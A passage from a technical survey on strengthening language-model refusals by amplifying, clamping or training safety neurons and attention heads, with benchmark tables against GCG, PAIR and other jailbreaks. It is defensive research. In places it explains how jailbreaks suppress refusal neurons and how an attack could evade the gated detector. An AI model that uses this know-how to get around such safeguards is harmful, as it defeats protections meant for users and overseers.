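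The harmless prompt starts with the higher score, so any threshold low enough to make the model refuse the harmful prompt would make it refuse the harmless one too. Amplification reverses their order because the safety neurons add more to the harmful prompt's score (0.6) than to the harmless prompt's (0.35). If they added 0.6 to both, no amplification factor would separate the prompts. Amplification is therefore useful only to the extent that the selected components respond specifically to harm. LLaMA-2's refusal heads are a poor choice by this standard, because they contribute about 60% as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones.

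In this example, scaling cannot help if an attack silences the safety neurons. Their contribution is then zero, so the harmful prompt scores 1.0 however large the factor is. If the attack makes their contribution negative, amplification pushes the model further toward compliance. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that successful attacks suppress some refusal-related heads while others stay active, so a multiplier can strengthen only the signals that remain. In *Tripwire*, Zhao and colleagues instead hold neurons at a fixed value, which no prompt can suppress.

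Real models generate each word from a probability distribution rather than applying a single fixed threshold, and scaling also changes how later layers behave. In practice, a factor that is too large can cause over-refusal or, worse, make the model less safe.

### What happens as the factor grows

Chu and colleagues tried a range of factors. In the first three rows of the next table, they doubled the top 3% of detection heads, varied the factor for the top 3% of refusal heads, and left the neurons unchanged. In the last three rows, they doubled both kinds of head and varied the factor for the top 1% of neurons. As before, the numbers are safety rates under GCG and ADV-LLM.

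| Factor varied | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal heads × 2 | 99 / 89 | 85 / 92 | 84 / 48 | 28 / 41 | 54 / 12 | 94 / 19 |
| Refusal heads × 3 | 90 / 94 | 53 / 27 | 88 / 85 | 50 / 49 | 34 / 29 | 94 / 35 |
| Refusal heads × 4 | 49 / 46 | 5 / 5 | 47 / 65 | 48 / 43 | 11 / 10 | 28 / 38 |
| Neurons × 1.5 | 98 / 27 | 98 / 99 | 93 / 68 | 40 / 71 | 92 / 43 | 100 / 29 |
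| Neurons × 2.0 | 72 / 33 | 96 / 100 | 97 / 81 | 73 / 77 | 97 / 100 | 99 / 58 |
| Neurons × 2.5 | 9 / 5 | 97 / 100 | 98 / 96 | 83 / 77 | 90 / 93 | 86 / 79 |

LLaMA-2 is very sensitive to scaling its refusal heads. Its safety rate under GCG falls from 85% to 53% to 5% as the factor rises from 2 to 3 to 4, compared with about 55% for the original model. Scaling its neurons causes no such drop at any factor in the table. LLaMA-3 is less sensitive to scaling its refusal heads, but its safety rate falls from 98% to 72% to 9% as its neurons are scaled up. Mistral's safety rate keeps rising across the same neuron factors.

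The standard factors of 2.0 and 1.5 are therefore a compromise that works poorly for some models. Qwen2.5 does much better with its neurons scaled by 2.0, scoring 100% under ADV-LLM instead of 43%. Anyone who tunes the factors for each model should choose them on one set of attacks and report results on another, because picking the best result from a large grid exaggerates the gain.

#### The number of heads matters as much as the factor

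The same grids cover edits to the top 1% and 5% of heads. Doubling a head's output is like adding one more copy of the head, and quadrupling it is like adding three. Multiplying the number of heads by one less than the scaling factor therefore roughly measures the total added output. The next table orders the GCG results by this measure. LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 both have 1,024 heads, and the detection heads are always doubled and equal in number to the refusal heads.

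| Refusal heads | Factor | Extra copies | LLaMA-2 | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 89% | 91% |
| 10 | 3 | 20 | 97% | 91% |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 89% | 91% |
| 31 | 2 | 31 | 85% | 99% |
| 51 | 2 | 51 | 87% | 99% |
| 31 | 3 | 62 | 53% | 90% |
| 31 | 4 | 93 | 5% | 49% |
| 51 | 3 | 102 | 3% | 68% |
| 51 | 4 | 153 | 1% | 2% |

Both models stay fairly safe up to about 50 extra copies, and beyond that LLaMA-2 fails sooner than LLaMA-3. The measure can't predict exact scores because it ignores differences between heads, and because the number of doubled detection heads also changes between rows. Still, it shows that a factor of 4 can be harmless on 10 heads and disastrous on 31, so a recommended factor is of little use without the number of components it applies to.

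#### Broken text or compliance

A low safety rate at a high scaling factor could mean that the model carries out harmful requests, or that its output is incoherent and the judge flags it as unsafe. Chu and colleagues don't say which, and they don't show replies from the failed settings. The distinction matters because incoherent output makes the model useless but not dangerous in the way that working instructions would.

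They also compared Llama Guard's judgments with a human annotator's on a sample of 100 replies from original and edited models. The annotator called 94% of the edited models' replies safe, while Llama Guard called only 78% safe. For the original models, the figures were 68% and 63%. Since the annotator counted incoherent text as safe, Llama Guard may be flagging some odd but harmless text that editing produces, in which case the low scores exaggerate the danger. But these replies came from models with moderate factors, so they are weak evidence about models with extreme ones.

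General accuracy gives mixed evidence on whether these failures reflect damage to the model or compliance. When Chu's group tripled Qwen3's detection heads and doubled its refusal heads, its safety rate under GCG dropped to 59% and its MMLU accuracy fell from 72.6% to 43.5%, which suggests widespread damage. LLaMA-3's failure under ADV-LLM looks different, since adding neurons at 1.5 times their normal strength barely changed its accuracy but cut the share of replies with a refusal phrase from 92% to 24%. The model could still answer exam questions, so it may have been complying with these prompts. There are no accuracy figures for the settings with refusal heads at 3 or 4 times or neurons at 2.5 times their normal strength. Reading a few dozen replies from each would probably show whether the model was complying.

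Normalization is one likely reason large factors do damage. The model rescales the residual stream to a roughly constant size before each attention or MLP block. If the stream consists of a refusal signal of length 3 and a perpendicular part of length 4 that carries everything else, its total length is 5, and rescaling it to length 1 gives parts of 0.6 and 0.8. Tripling the refusal signal changes the original lengths to 9 and 4, which rescale to about 0.91 and 0.41. The refusal signal that reaches later layers has grown by only about half, while the rest of the information has shrunk by about half. Beyond some point, a larger factor adds little refusal and mainly shrinks the information needed to interpret the request and write a sensible reply.

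### Amplifying neurons in multimodal models

*SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that accept images and sound as well as text. Such models are often easier to attack because an attacker can put the harmful part of a request in a picture or a recording. Yu's group looked for neurons that matter for safety in every type of input, assuming that a harmful request produces similar internal signals in any of these formats.

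They score a neuron by the length of its average output, which is close to the removal score for MLP neurons. For each layer, they take the top 3% on 472 harmful prompts and discard any that are also in the top 3% on 1,000 ordinary ones. They do this separately for text, text with images and text with audio, then keep only the neurons that appear in all three sets. During generation, they replace the activation $a_j$ of each of these neurons with

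$$\tilde a_j=(1+\alpha)\,a_j,\qquad\alpha=2$$

Here $\alpha$ is the amount added, so the formula triples the activation. By Chu's way of counting, the factor is 3.

Yu and colleagues put an instruction before every harmful prompt, telling the model that the request is harmful and that it should refuse, because a jailbreak might otherwise keep the safety neurons from activating. They left the ordinary prompts unchanged, so the search could also select neurons that merely respond to the instruction. Such neurons would pass the comparison with ordinary prompts and, since the instruction is the same each time, could appear in all three sets. The selected neurons are clearly related to safety, though. Setting them to zero raised the average attack success rate of Qwen2.5-Omni from 29.1% to 45.2%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons in the same layers raised it only to 30.4%.

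The table shows attack success rates on Omni-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests in several formats, before and after amplification. The judge was Qwen3Guard.

| Input | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | VITA-1.5 | MiniCPM-o-2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.8% → 0.4% | 10.0% → 1.4% | 10.4% → 8.2% |
| Text and image | 51.2% → 12.2% | 46.0% → 17.0% | 59.4% → 29.4% |
| Text and audio | 23.2% → 8.0% | 22.0% → 3.2% | 60.2% → 8.2% |
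| Text, image and audio | 40.0% → 12.6% | 32.6% → 5.4% | 69.4% → 26.8% |

The effect also carried over to video, although the researchers used no video to find the neurons. With text, audio and video together, the attack success rate fell from 37.8% to 6.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 32.4% to 4.2% for VITA. This supports the idea that the neurons respond to something more general than one type of input. The paper doesn't test the effect of tripling random neurons, which would have made the evidence stronger. It compares with random neurons only when zeroing or training them.

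More amplification again stopped helping after a point. On Qwen2.5-Omni, attack success fell as $\alpha$ rose to 2 and then went back up, while general ability declined. On VITA, attack success fell until the selection reached 5% of neurons per layer, then rose. Yu's group tuned $\alpha$ on the same benchmark and input type that they report for Qwen2.5-Omni. MiniCPM gives the fairest test because they did not use it to choose either $\alpha$ or the share of neurons. It still improved a great deal, but more than a quarter of the attacks that combined all three input types succeeded.

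Tripling the neurons in these models did no obvious harm, whereas LLaMA-3 collapsed with its neurons scaled by only 2.5. The factors aren't comparable, because the two groups chose different neurons in different numbers and Chu's group had also doubled many heads. Yu and colleagues consider a uniform factor a limitation because it cannot adapt to differences between neurons or between models.

### A separate factor for each neuron

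In *CANS*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate a separate scaling factor for every MLP neuron from two numbers per neuron, instead of choosing some neurons and scaling them all equally. The first number, $g_j$, is how fast amplifying neuron $j$ raises the probability of refusal words. They estimate it from the unedited model's refusals of harmful prompts, using only the first phrase that signals a refusal. The second, $F_j$, measures how strongly the same change disturbs the model's predictions on general text from Wikipedia. It includes a small constant that keeps it from being close to zero.

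If $\Delta_j=\alpha_j-1$ is the change to a neuron's factor, the task is to get the most benefit for a limited total cost:

$$\max_{\Delta}\;\sum_j g_j\Delta_j\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac12\sum_j F_j\Delta_j^2\le\epsilon$$

The cost grows with the square of the change, so many small changes are cheaper than a few large ones. At the best solution, a little more spending must bring the same benefit at every neuron, which means that $g_j$ is proportional to $F_j\Delta_j$. Solving for the factor gives

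$$\alpha_j=1+c\,\frac{g_j}{F_j},\qquad c=\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/F_k}}$$

where $c$ makes the changes use up exactly the budget $\epsilon$. For instance, take $c=0.3$ and two neurons that both have a benefit of 2. If the first has a cost of 1 and the second a cost of 4, their factors are 1.6 and 1.15. A neuron with a benefit of −2 and a cost of 1 gets a factor of 0.4, because turning it down makes refusal more likely. For safety, Wu's group limit all factors to between 0.25 and 1.75, then multiply them into the output columns, so the edited model runs at its original speed.

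On HarmBench, this reduced the attack success rate of Qwen3-4B from 15.50% to 1.75%, and the average score on three tests of general ability fell by 1.11 points. On Llama 3, Wu and colleagues compared their method, CANS, with a simpler one that picks neurons by benefit alone and scales them all equally. Both controlled harmful replies about equally well, but general ability fell by 8.56 points with the simpler method and by 3.56 with CANS. Individual scaling factors probably explain part of this difference, but CANS also spreads its changes over all neurons and accounts for the loss of general ability, so the comparison doesn't show how much each feature contributes.

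The formula relies on approximations that hold best for small changes. Wu's group checked them by halving the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, and nearly all predictions were within 20% of the measured effect. The formula also assumes that each neuron's effect is independent of the others. The weight-copying experiments by Zong and colleagues give reason to doubt this, because blocks of layers that transferred almost no refusal when copied separately transferred a lot when copied together.

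Another weakness is the target. The method rewards refusal words, so it could favor neurons that control only how a refusal sounds.

### A factor that changes with the prompt

In the illustration, the range of useful factors was narrow because both prompts had to share one factor. With a factor of 1.5 for the harmful prompt and 1 for the harmless one, the problem disappears. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, do something like this with attention heads. Their method learns which heads to scale and calculates a new factor for each of them at every token of the prompt:

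$$\alpha=\exp\!\left[\lambda\,\phi\!\left(\frac{\tilde q^{\top}v}{\sqrt{d}}+b\right)\right]$$

The vector $\tilde q$ is the head's query, rescaled to a standard size, and has $d$ entries. The query helps determine where the head attends. The vector $v$ and the number $b$ are learned separately for each head, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function, and $\lambda$ limits how far the factor can move from 1. The exponential is always positive, so a factor can strengthen or weaken a head's output but never reverse it.

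Training does not change the model's weights. The examples pair harmful prompts with refusals in the model's usual style and harmless prompts with the original model's replies. Training first adjusts the scaling factors for all heads, then searches for the best subset of heads while still adjusting the factors, and finally refines the factors for the selected heads. As few as 30 examples are enough. Scaling applies only while the model processes the prompt, but it affects the reply because each new token attends to stored information about the prompt.

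Obidov's group compared scaling factors that depend on the prompt with learned factors that stay fixed, using five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the average percentage of attacks the models rejected across nine attack types, six of which were absent from the training examples. Without any defense, the models rejected an average of 71.2%.

| Choice of heads | Factors depend on the prompt | Fixed factors |
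|---|---|---|
| Learned together with the factors | 96.58% | 82.87% |
| Made before learning the factors | 92.65% | 80.78% |

Letting the factors vary with the prompt gained 12 to 14 points, much more than learning the choice of heads together with the factors. All four versions still answered about 97% of ordinary requests, so the extra rejections did not come from refusing everything. The benefit varied widely between models. When heads and factors were learned together, fixed factors did almost as well as varying ones on Llama 3.1 8B (98.1% against 99.6%) but much worse on OpenChat-3.5 (56.3% against 91.6%). Prompt-dependent factors also use many more learned parameters than fixed ones, which may explain some of their advantage.

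The method rejected the most attacks when it scaled about 20 to 30% of all heads, several times the share that Chu's group edits. The share of heads that carry refusal may be smaller, because many of the learned factors may stay close to 1 and others weaken heads that interfere with refusal. Scaling every head rejected fewer attacks, 92.26%. Obidov and colleagues also tried giving each number in a head's output its own factor, which changes the output's direction as well as its length. This rejected about as many attacks but refused more harmless requests.

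The model must compute prompt-dependent factors for each new prompt, so they cannot be saved into the weights. Computing them raised the average generation time from 197 to 202 milliseconds per reply. Because the method multiplies a head's output, it also cannot restore a head whose output an attack has reduced to zero.

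## Strengthening by holding neurons at a fixed value

Multiplying a neuron's output has no effect if an attack has already silenced the neuron. *Tripwire*, which Zhao, Li, Zhang and Sun posted in August 2026, instead clamps the selected neurons, holding each one at its average value on harmful prompts whatever the input. Later layers therefore keep receiving the signal that normally comes with a harmful request, and the model's existing safety training turns that signal into a refusal. The method needs no further training.

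The clamp acts mainly in the middle layers of the model. The number of selected neurons peaks around layers 12 to 16 in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and most of those in Qwen2.5 7B are in layers 15 to 21. Scaling one layer at a time, a quite different method, had pointed to layers in the same ranges, layer 13 in Llama 3.1 and layer 18 in Qwen2.5.

### One neuron, multiplied and clamped

*Tripwire* clamps individual gate and up rows, so each clamp fixes one of the two factors in a hidden unit's activation, $\sigma(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$. In Llama and Qwen models, $\sigma(n)=n/(1+e^{-n})$. Suppose the gate value $g\cdot x$ averages 2.0 on harmful prompts and 0.5 on harmless ones, and a jailbreak pushes it down to 0. If the up factor is always 1, the hidden unit has these activations:

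| Prompt | Gate value | Original | Output doubled | Gate clamped at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 2.0 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 1.76 |
| Disguised harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.76 |

Doubling widens the gap between the plain harmful prompt and the harmless one, but it has no effect on the disguised prompt. The clamp restores the full signal on the disguised prompt and also produces it on the harmless one.

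In a real model the up factor varies too, so if only one row is clamped, an attack could still weaken some units through the other. Even with its gate clamped, a unit adds nothing to the residual stream if its up row falls to zero, and it pushes the opposite way if the up row turns negative. The unit's output is constant only if both rows are clamped.

### An earlier clamp on a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) had already tried clamping, using sparse autoencoder features instead of individual neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the residual stream as a long list of features, most of them zero at any given token. They trained one and applied it after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. They identified the features that were active while the model refused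 a single request for instructions to make a Molotov cocktail, then tested the effect of holding these features at high values.

The best of the 24,576 features also worked on other requests. Holding it at 10 raised the refusal rate on a varied set of unsafe prompts from 58% to 91%, and holding it at 12 raised the rate to 96%. The average success rate of Crescendo, an attack that builds up to a harmful request over several turns, fell from 56% to 43% with the feature held at 10 and to 33% with it held at 12.

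The clamp value needed to block an attack depended on the attack. Holding two features at 6 cut the success rate of GCG from 54% to 3%. Against PAIR, holding one feature at 6 cut the success rate only from 91% to 82%, while holding it at 12 cut the rate to 10%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that GCG works partly by suppressing refusal features, in which case a modest clamp is enough to undo it. PAIR instead rewords the request until it seems acceptable, so the clamp may have to outweigh everything else the model has inferred from the prompt. This explanation is tentative because the two tests used different numbers of features.

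Holding the feature at 12 also lowered MMLU accuracy from 69% to 36%, even though the model did not refuse any of the exam questions. Clamping an unrelated feature for philosophy did a lot of damage too, so the problem seems to come from forcing any feature on at every token. O'Brien's group therefore recommended steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as questionable. Another reason *Tripwire* may do less damage is that it holds neurons at values they typically reach on harmful prompts.

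### Suppressing the harmful content instead

The opposite strategy leaves refusal alone and blocks the harmful content. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TraceRouter* that suppressing a few isolated neurons fails because harmful meaning can take other routes through the network. Their method looks for the layer where harmful meaning first emerges and uses a sparse autoencoder to find the neurons there that respond to it. It then sets those neurons to zero and measures how much every later neuron changes. A later neuron scores high if it activates often and strongly and changes a lot. The method multiplies the activations of the high-scoring neurons by $1-\lambda$, so $\lambda=1$ removes them.

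Blocking the routes does work, although Zhao, Li and colleagues prefer to trigger refusal because there are so many routes. On Llama 3 8B, Shi and colleagues raised the average share of attacks defeated from 63.2% to 99.6% across five kinds of attack. The disagreement is mostly about how much blocking the routes worsens ordinary answers.

*TraceRouter* and *Tripwire* both look for parts of the model that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. *TraceRouter* weakens those parts while *Tripwire* holds their activations high, yet both reduce successful attacks. Perhaps the two methods find mostly different neurons. Or perhaps a model can't give a harmful answer once it no longer represents what the request was about, even if its refusal signal is also weaker. Applying each intervention to the neurons the other method selected would help settle this.

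### Writing the clamp into the weights

A program can apply the clamp while the model runs, by overwriting the selected values at every token. The same effect can also be saved permanently in the weights. A row of a matrix can have a bias, a constant added to its dot product:

$$n(x)=g\cdot x+b$$

In the Llama and Qwen models tested, the gate and up rows have no bias, so $b=0$. The edit sets the row's weights to zero and its bias to the neuron's harmful average $\mu_h$:

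$$g\leftarrow 0,\quad b\leftarrow\mu_h\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n(x)=0\cdot x+\mu_h=\mu_h$$

For example, a neuron might have weights $g=(0.5,\,0.75)$ and an average value of 2.0 on harmful inputs. A harmful input $x=(1,\,2)$ gives $0.5+1.5=2.0$, and a harmless input $x=(1,\,0)$ gives 0.5. After the edit, the weights are $(0,\,0)$ and the bias is 2.0, so both inputs give 2.0.

Clamping the neurons at runtime and editing the weights are mathematically identical as long as the clamp applies to every token of every request. In experiments on three models, each with two sizes of neuron set, the always-on clamp and the edited weights had the same attack success rate to one decimal place in all six cases. The edited model also runs at its original speed, although software that expects no bias in these matrices needs a small change to load it.

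#### What the edited neuron can no longer do

An edited neuron has the same value whether the prompt asks how to build a bomb or how to bake bread, so the permanent version of the edit pushes harmless requests toward refusal along with harmful ones.

The invented prompts from the scaling example show how clamping differs from scaling. The model refuses at a score of 1.8 or higher. Without the safety neurons, the disguised harmful prompt scores 1.0 and the harmless question about killing a Python process scores 1.3. If a clamp makes the safety neurons add 0.9 to every prompt's score, the scores become 1.9 and 2.2, and the model refuses both. No clamp value would make the model refuse only the harmful prompt, because the clamp adds the same amount to both scores and the harmless one starts higher. Scaling could separate the two because the safety neurons responded more strongly to the harmful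 prompt.

A permanently clamped model does not refuse everything, because the unedited neurons and attention heads can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Clamping effectively lowers the threshold for refusing.

### Letting a detector switch the clamp on

The gated version of *Tripwire* avoids most of this problem. Before any clamping, a detector checks the selected neurons' activations for signs that the request is harmful. The program clamps the neurons only if the request looks harmful, and otherwise the original model answers.

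Both parts of this idea have precedents. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) describes a method that checks a condition once, while the model processes the prompt, and adds a steering vector at every later step if the condition holds. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024), another version of the paper by Chen and colleagues, uses the activations of safety neurons to predict whether a reply will be harmful before the model writes it. That system refuses outright when it predicts harm, whereas *Tripwire* changes the model's internal state and lets the model write the reply.

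As a result, neither kind of detector error is necessarily fatal. After a false alarm, a harmless request goes to the clamped model, which may still answer it. After a miss, a harmful request goes to the original model, which may still refuse. If the detector misses a share $m$ of attack prompts, and these are as likely to succeed as any others, the overall attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{gated}}=(1-m)\,\text{ASR}_{\text{clamped}}+m\,\text{ASR}_{\text{original}}$$

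### Results on four models

Zhao, Li and colleagues used the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and four attacks: GCG, AmpleGCG, Jailbreak-R1 and one they call AutoDAN, which is probably PAIR. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained harmful content. They clamped about 1,000 neurons in the small sets and 2,500 in the large ones, and doubled both numbers for the 32-billion-parameter model.

They compared *Tripwire* with *TraceRouter* and three other defenses:

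- RepE comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, which introduced a general approach to reading and controlling a model's internal states. Here it steers the model along a direction computed from differences between average internal states.
- LED, by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, is an earlier method from largely the same group. It removes runs of layers to see which ones the model needs in order to refuse. It then retrains these and a few middle layers so that the late layers that favor harmful replies produce safe ones instead.
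- DELMAN, by Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *DELMAN*, links harmful words to a safe reply. It averages the MLP's hidden activations for a word such as "bomb" over five sentences, finds an output vector that makes a safe reply likely, and changes the down-projection weights so that the first produces the second. A penalty discourages changes to the model's answers to harmless questions such as "What is a bomb?"

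The table gives the average attack success rate over the four attacks.

| Defense | Form | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0% | 33.1% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| RepE | While running | 12.6% | 8.3% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| TraceRouter | While running | 2.2% | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| Tripwire, small set | Gated | 6.5% | 1.3% | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Tripwire, large set | Gated | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
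| DELMAN | Permanent | 4.3% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 5.0% |
| LED | Permanent | 4.4% | 3.8% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Tripwire, small set | Permanent | 6.3% | 1.1% | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Tripwire, large set | Permanent | 0.8% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

With the large set, *Tripwire* has the lowest rate among the permanent edits on every model. The small set does worse than both DELMAN and LED on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 7B, so the result depends heavily on the number of neurons clamped. *TraceRouter* comes closer to *Tripwire* than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a range of 2.2% to 4.9% for *TraceRouter*, DELMAN and LED on the three smaller models, but *TraceRouter* scored 1.2% on Llama 3.1 and 1.9% on Qwen2.5 7B, where it matched the gated clamp.

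The averages also combine easy and hard attacks. Most of the defenses stopped GCG and AmpleGCG, whose optimized strings look like gibberish. The readable prompts from the other two attacks were harder to stop, and Jailbreak-R1 got past many of the defenses because its prompts are so varied.

#### Which model the attacks targeted

Zhao, Li and colleagues appear to have optimized the GCG strings against the undefended models. They say GCG did poorly on the undefended 32B model because searching for a string is harder on larger models, which implies that they ran the search on that model. AmpleGCG and Jailbreak-R1 are trained in advance and generate prompts without further optimization. PAIR adjusts its prompts based on the target's replies, so it could have adapted to the clamp if those replies came from the clamped model.

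The table therefore mainly shows how well the clamp stops attacks prepared without knowledge of it. O'Brien's GCG results have the same limitation, because the attack strings came from the unsteered model or from other models. An attacker who optimizes against the clamped model could do better.

#### How often the detector missed an attack

The gated version's rates are only 0.2 to 0.5 points higher than the permanent version's. Putting the large-set results into the formula above gives an estimate of the detector's misses. For Llama 2,

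$$m=\frac{1.1-0.8}{43.0-0.8}\approx0.7\%$$

The same calculation gives 0.6% for Llama 3.1, 1.3% for Qwen2.5 7B and 3.0% for Qwen2.5 32B. These figures are rough, because a gap of 0.3 points is only about six replies if each attack covered all 520 requests. Even so, the detector must have caught nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Other detectors have done much worse on unfamiliar prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the internal states of several open models, each with one harmful and one harmless dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on BeaverTails and Alpaca was 99.5% accurate on new prompts from those datasets, but it recognized only 42% of AdvBench prompts and 29% of HarmBench prompts as harmful. The classifiers also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as the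 question about the Python process. Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness.

*Tripwire* chose its neurons using HarmBench and tested its detector on attacks built from a different dataset, AdvBench. But both datasets consist largely of direct instructions to do something harmful, so this was a fairly easy test. The ordinary questions used to check for false alarms were also easy, because few of them look dangerous.

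David and Fomin (2026) ran a tougher test in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They trained detectors on several safety datasets and tested them on one left out of training, repeating this across 13 datasets. When they added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, the detectors got better at ranking malicious prompts above harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. The labels "A or B" worked about as well as "malicious or benign". But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, David and Fomin say the share of malicious prompts their detectors caught was in the same range as the 43% reported by another study.

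With a detector that caught only 43% of attacks, the formula gives a gated attack success rate of about 19% on Llama 3.1, compared with the 0.5% that *Tripwire* achieved. The gated version's protection therefore depends almost entirely on how well its detector catches new attacks.

The detector also has a weakness that a permanent clamp lacks. It reads the same neurons that the clamp controls, so an attack that keeps their activations low could evade the detector, and the clamp would never switch on. The detector therefore partly brings back the problem of silenced neurons that clamping was supposed to solve.

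### Choosing between the gated and permanent versions

A company that runs the model on its own servers can use either version. The gated version leaves the model unaltered for most ordinary requests, and it refused fewer than 4% of them in these tests. It takes 13 to 15% longer to generate replies, and someone has to choose the detector's threshold and keep testing the detector on new attacks. The permanent version has no detector to fool or maintain, but every harmless request goes through the altered model.

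The gated version offers little protection when a developer releases the weights publicly, because the gate is separate code that anyone running the model can leave out. The permanent edit is part of the downloaded file, but a developer who uses it must choose the number of neurons more carefully, because a larger set makes the model refuse many more ordinary questions. With the gate, going from the small set to the large one on Llama 2 raised those refusals only from 1.3% to 2.5%.

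## Strengthening by training only the selected components

With amplification and clamping, somebody has to choose a number, and a poor choice can make the model refuse harmless questions or comply with harmful ones. Training lets examples set the number instead. The developer collects harmful prompts paired with refusals and harmless prompts paired with helpful answers, then adjusts only the selected neurons until the model tends to give these replies. For a prompt $x$ with target reply $y$, the loss is the usual one for language models:

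$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The loss is small when the model gives each token $y_t$ of the target reply a high probability. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ shows how the loss responds to each weight, and ordinary fine-tuning moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. To train only some neurons, one adds a mask. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, write the step as

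$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,(M\odot\nabla\mathcal{L})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and $M$ is 1 for weights of the selected neurons and 0 for all others. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, so the other weights stay as they were.

### What training can do that scaling cannot

Training can change which inputs a neuron responds to. The gate row from the clamping example, with weights $(0.5,\,0.75)$, gives 2.0 on a plain harmful input of $(1,\,2)$ and 0.5 on a harmless input of $(1,\,0)$. If a jailbreak changes the harmful input to $(-1.5,\,1)$, the gate value falls to 0.

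The gradient for a row is a multiple of the row's input. If the neuron promotes refusal, the harmful example adds a positive multiple of $(1,\,2)$ to the weights and the harmless example subtracts a positive multiple of $(1,\,0)$. If both multiples are 1, the weights change by $(0,\,2)$ and become $(0.5,\,2.75)$.

| Prompt | Original gate value | Weights doubled | Clamped | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
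| Plain harmful | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Disguised harmful | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

Only the trained row responds to the disguised prompt without also responding more to the harmless one. The disguised prompt wasn't among the training examples, but the update works on it because that prompt's second number is positive, as it is for the plain harmful prompt but not for the harmless one. If the jailbreak had also hidden this feature, training on plain prompts would not have helped.

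### NeST: one shared update for each group of neurons

*NeST*, the 2026 method by Behrouzi and colleagues, relies on this kind of generalization. It selects neurons with the linear probe described earlier, which picks gate and up rows that are unusually active on harmful prompts. It then groups the selected neurons and trains one update for each group.

To group the neurons, the method reuses the probe's data, which hold one number per neuron for each prompt. A neuron's list of numbers across all the prompts is its activation profile. Within each layer, and separately for gate and up rows, the k-means algorithm sorts the profiles into $k$ groups so that each profile is close to its group's average. To choose $k$, the method computes a silhouette score for each possible grouping, the average over all neurons of

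$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is a neuron's mean distance to the others in its group and $b$ is its mean distance to the members of the nearest other group. A neuron with $a=2$ and $b=5$ scores 0.6, and a score near 1 means that the groups are clearly separate. The method uses the grouping with the highest score, or puts all the neurons in a single group if no score reaches a set threshold.

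Training then learns one vector $U_c$ for each group $c$ and adds it to the weights $W_i$ of every neuron $i$ in that group:

$$W_i' = W_i + U_{c(i)}$$

Training shifts the weights of every neuron in a group by the same learned vector, which preserves the differences between the neurons, and leaves the rest of the model frozen. The developer then permanently adds the learned vectors to the stored weights, so the finished model has the same structure and speed as the original.

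The neurons in a group share one update, so the method trains very few numbers. In Llama 3.2 1B, each row takes 2,048 inputs, and each of the 16 layers has two kinds of row. With one group of each kind per layer, the method would train $16\times2\times2{,}048\approx66{,}000$ numbers in a model with 1.2 billion weights. It changes more weights than that because each update applies to every neuron in its group. Averaged over the ten text models in the study, the method trains about 0.4 million numbers and changes about 5.3 million weights.

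Behrouzi's team compared the gradients of neurons in Llama 3.2 1B and found evidence that sharing is reasonable. Two neurons from the same group tended to have gradients in similar directions, while neurons from different groups often had nearly unrelated gradients. Neurons that respond to the same prompts therefore mostly need the same correction.

#### Training on plain requests, testing on disguised ones

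The training set has 20,000 examples, half of them harmful prompts with refusals and half ordinary reasoning questions with answers. All the harmful prompts are plainly worded requests from WildJailbreak. The test uses 1,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak that were not in the training set. An attack counts as successful if Qwen3Guard labels the reply unsafe and the reply contains no explicit refusal.

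Behrouzi's group compared *NeST* with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, and with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original matrices and trains a small addition to each one, the product of two thin matrices. At rank 1, the smallest size, these are a single column and a single row. All three methods trained on the same examples for five epochs, or passes through the training set. The table shows attack success rates for these methods and for the group's rerun of SN-Tune.

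| Model | Original | Full fine-tuning | Rank-1 LoRA | SN-Tune (rerun) | NeST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
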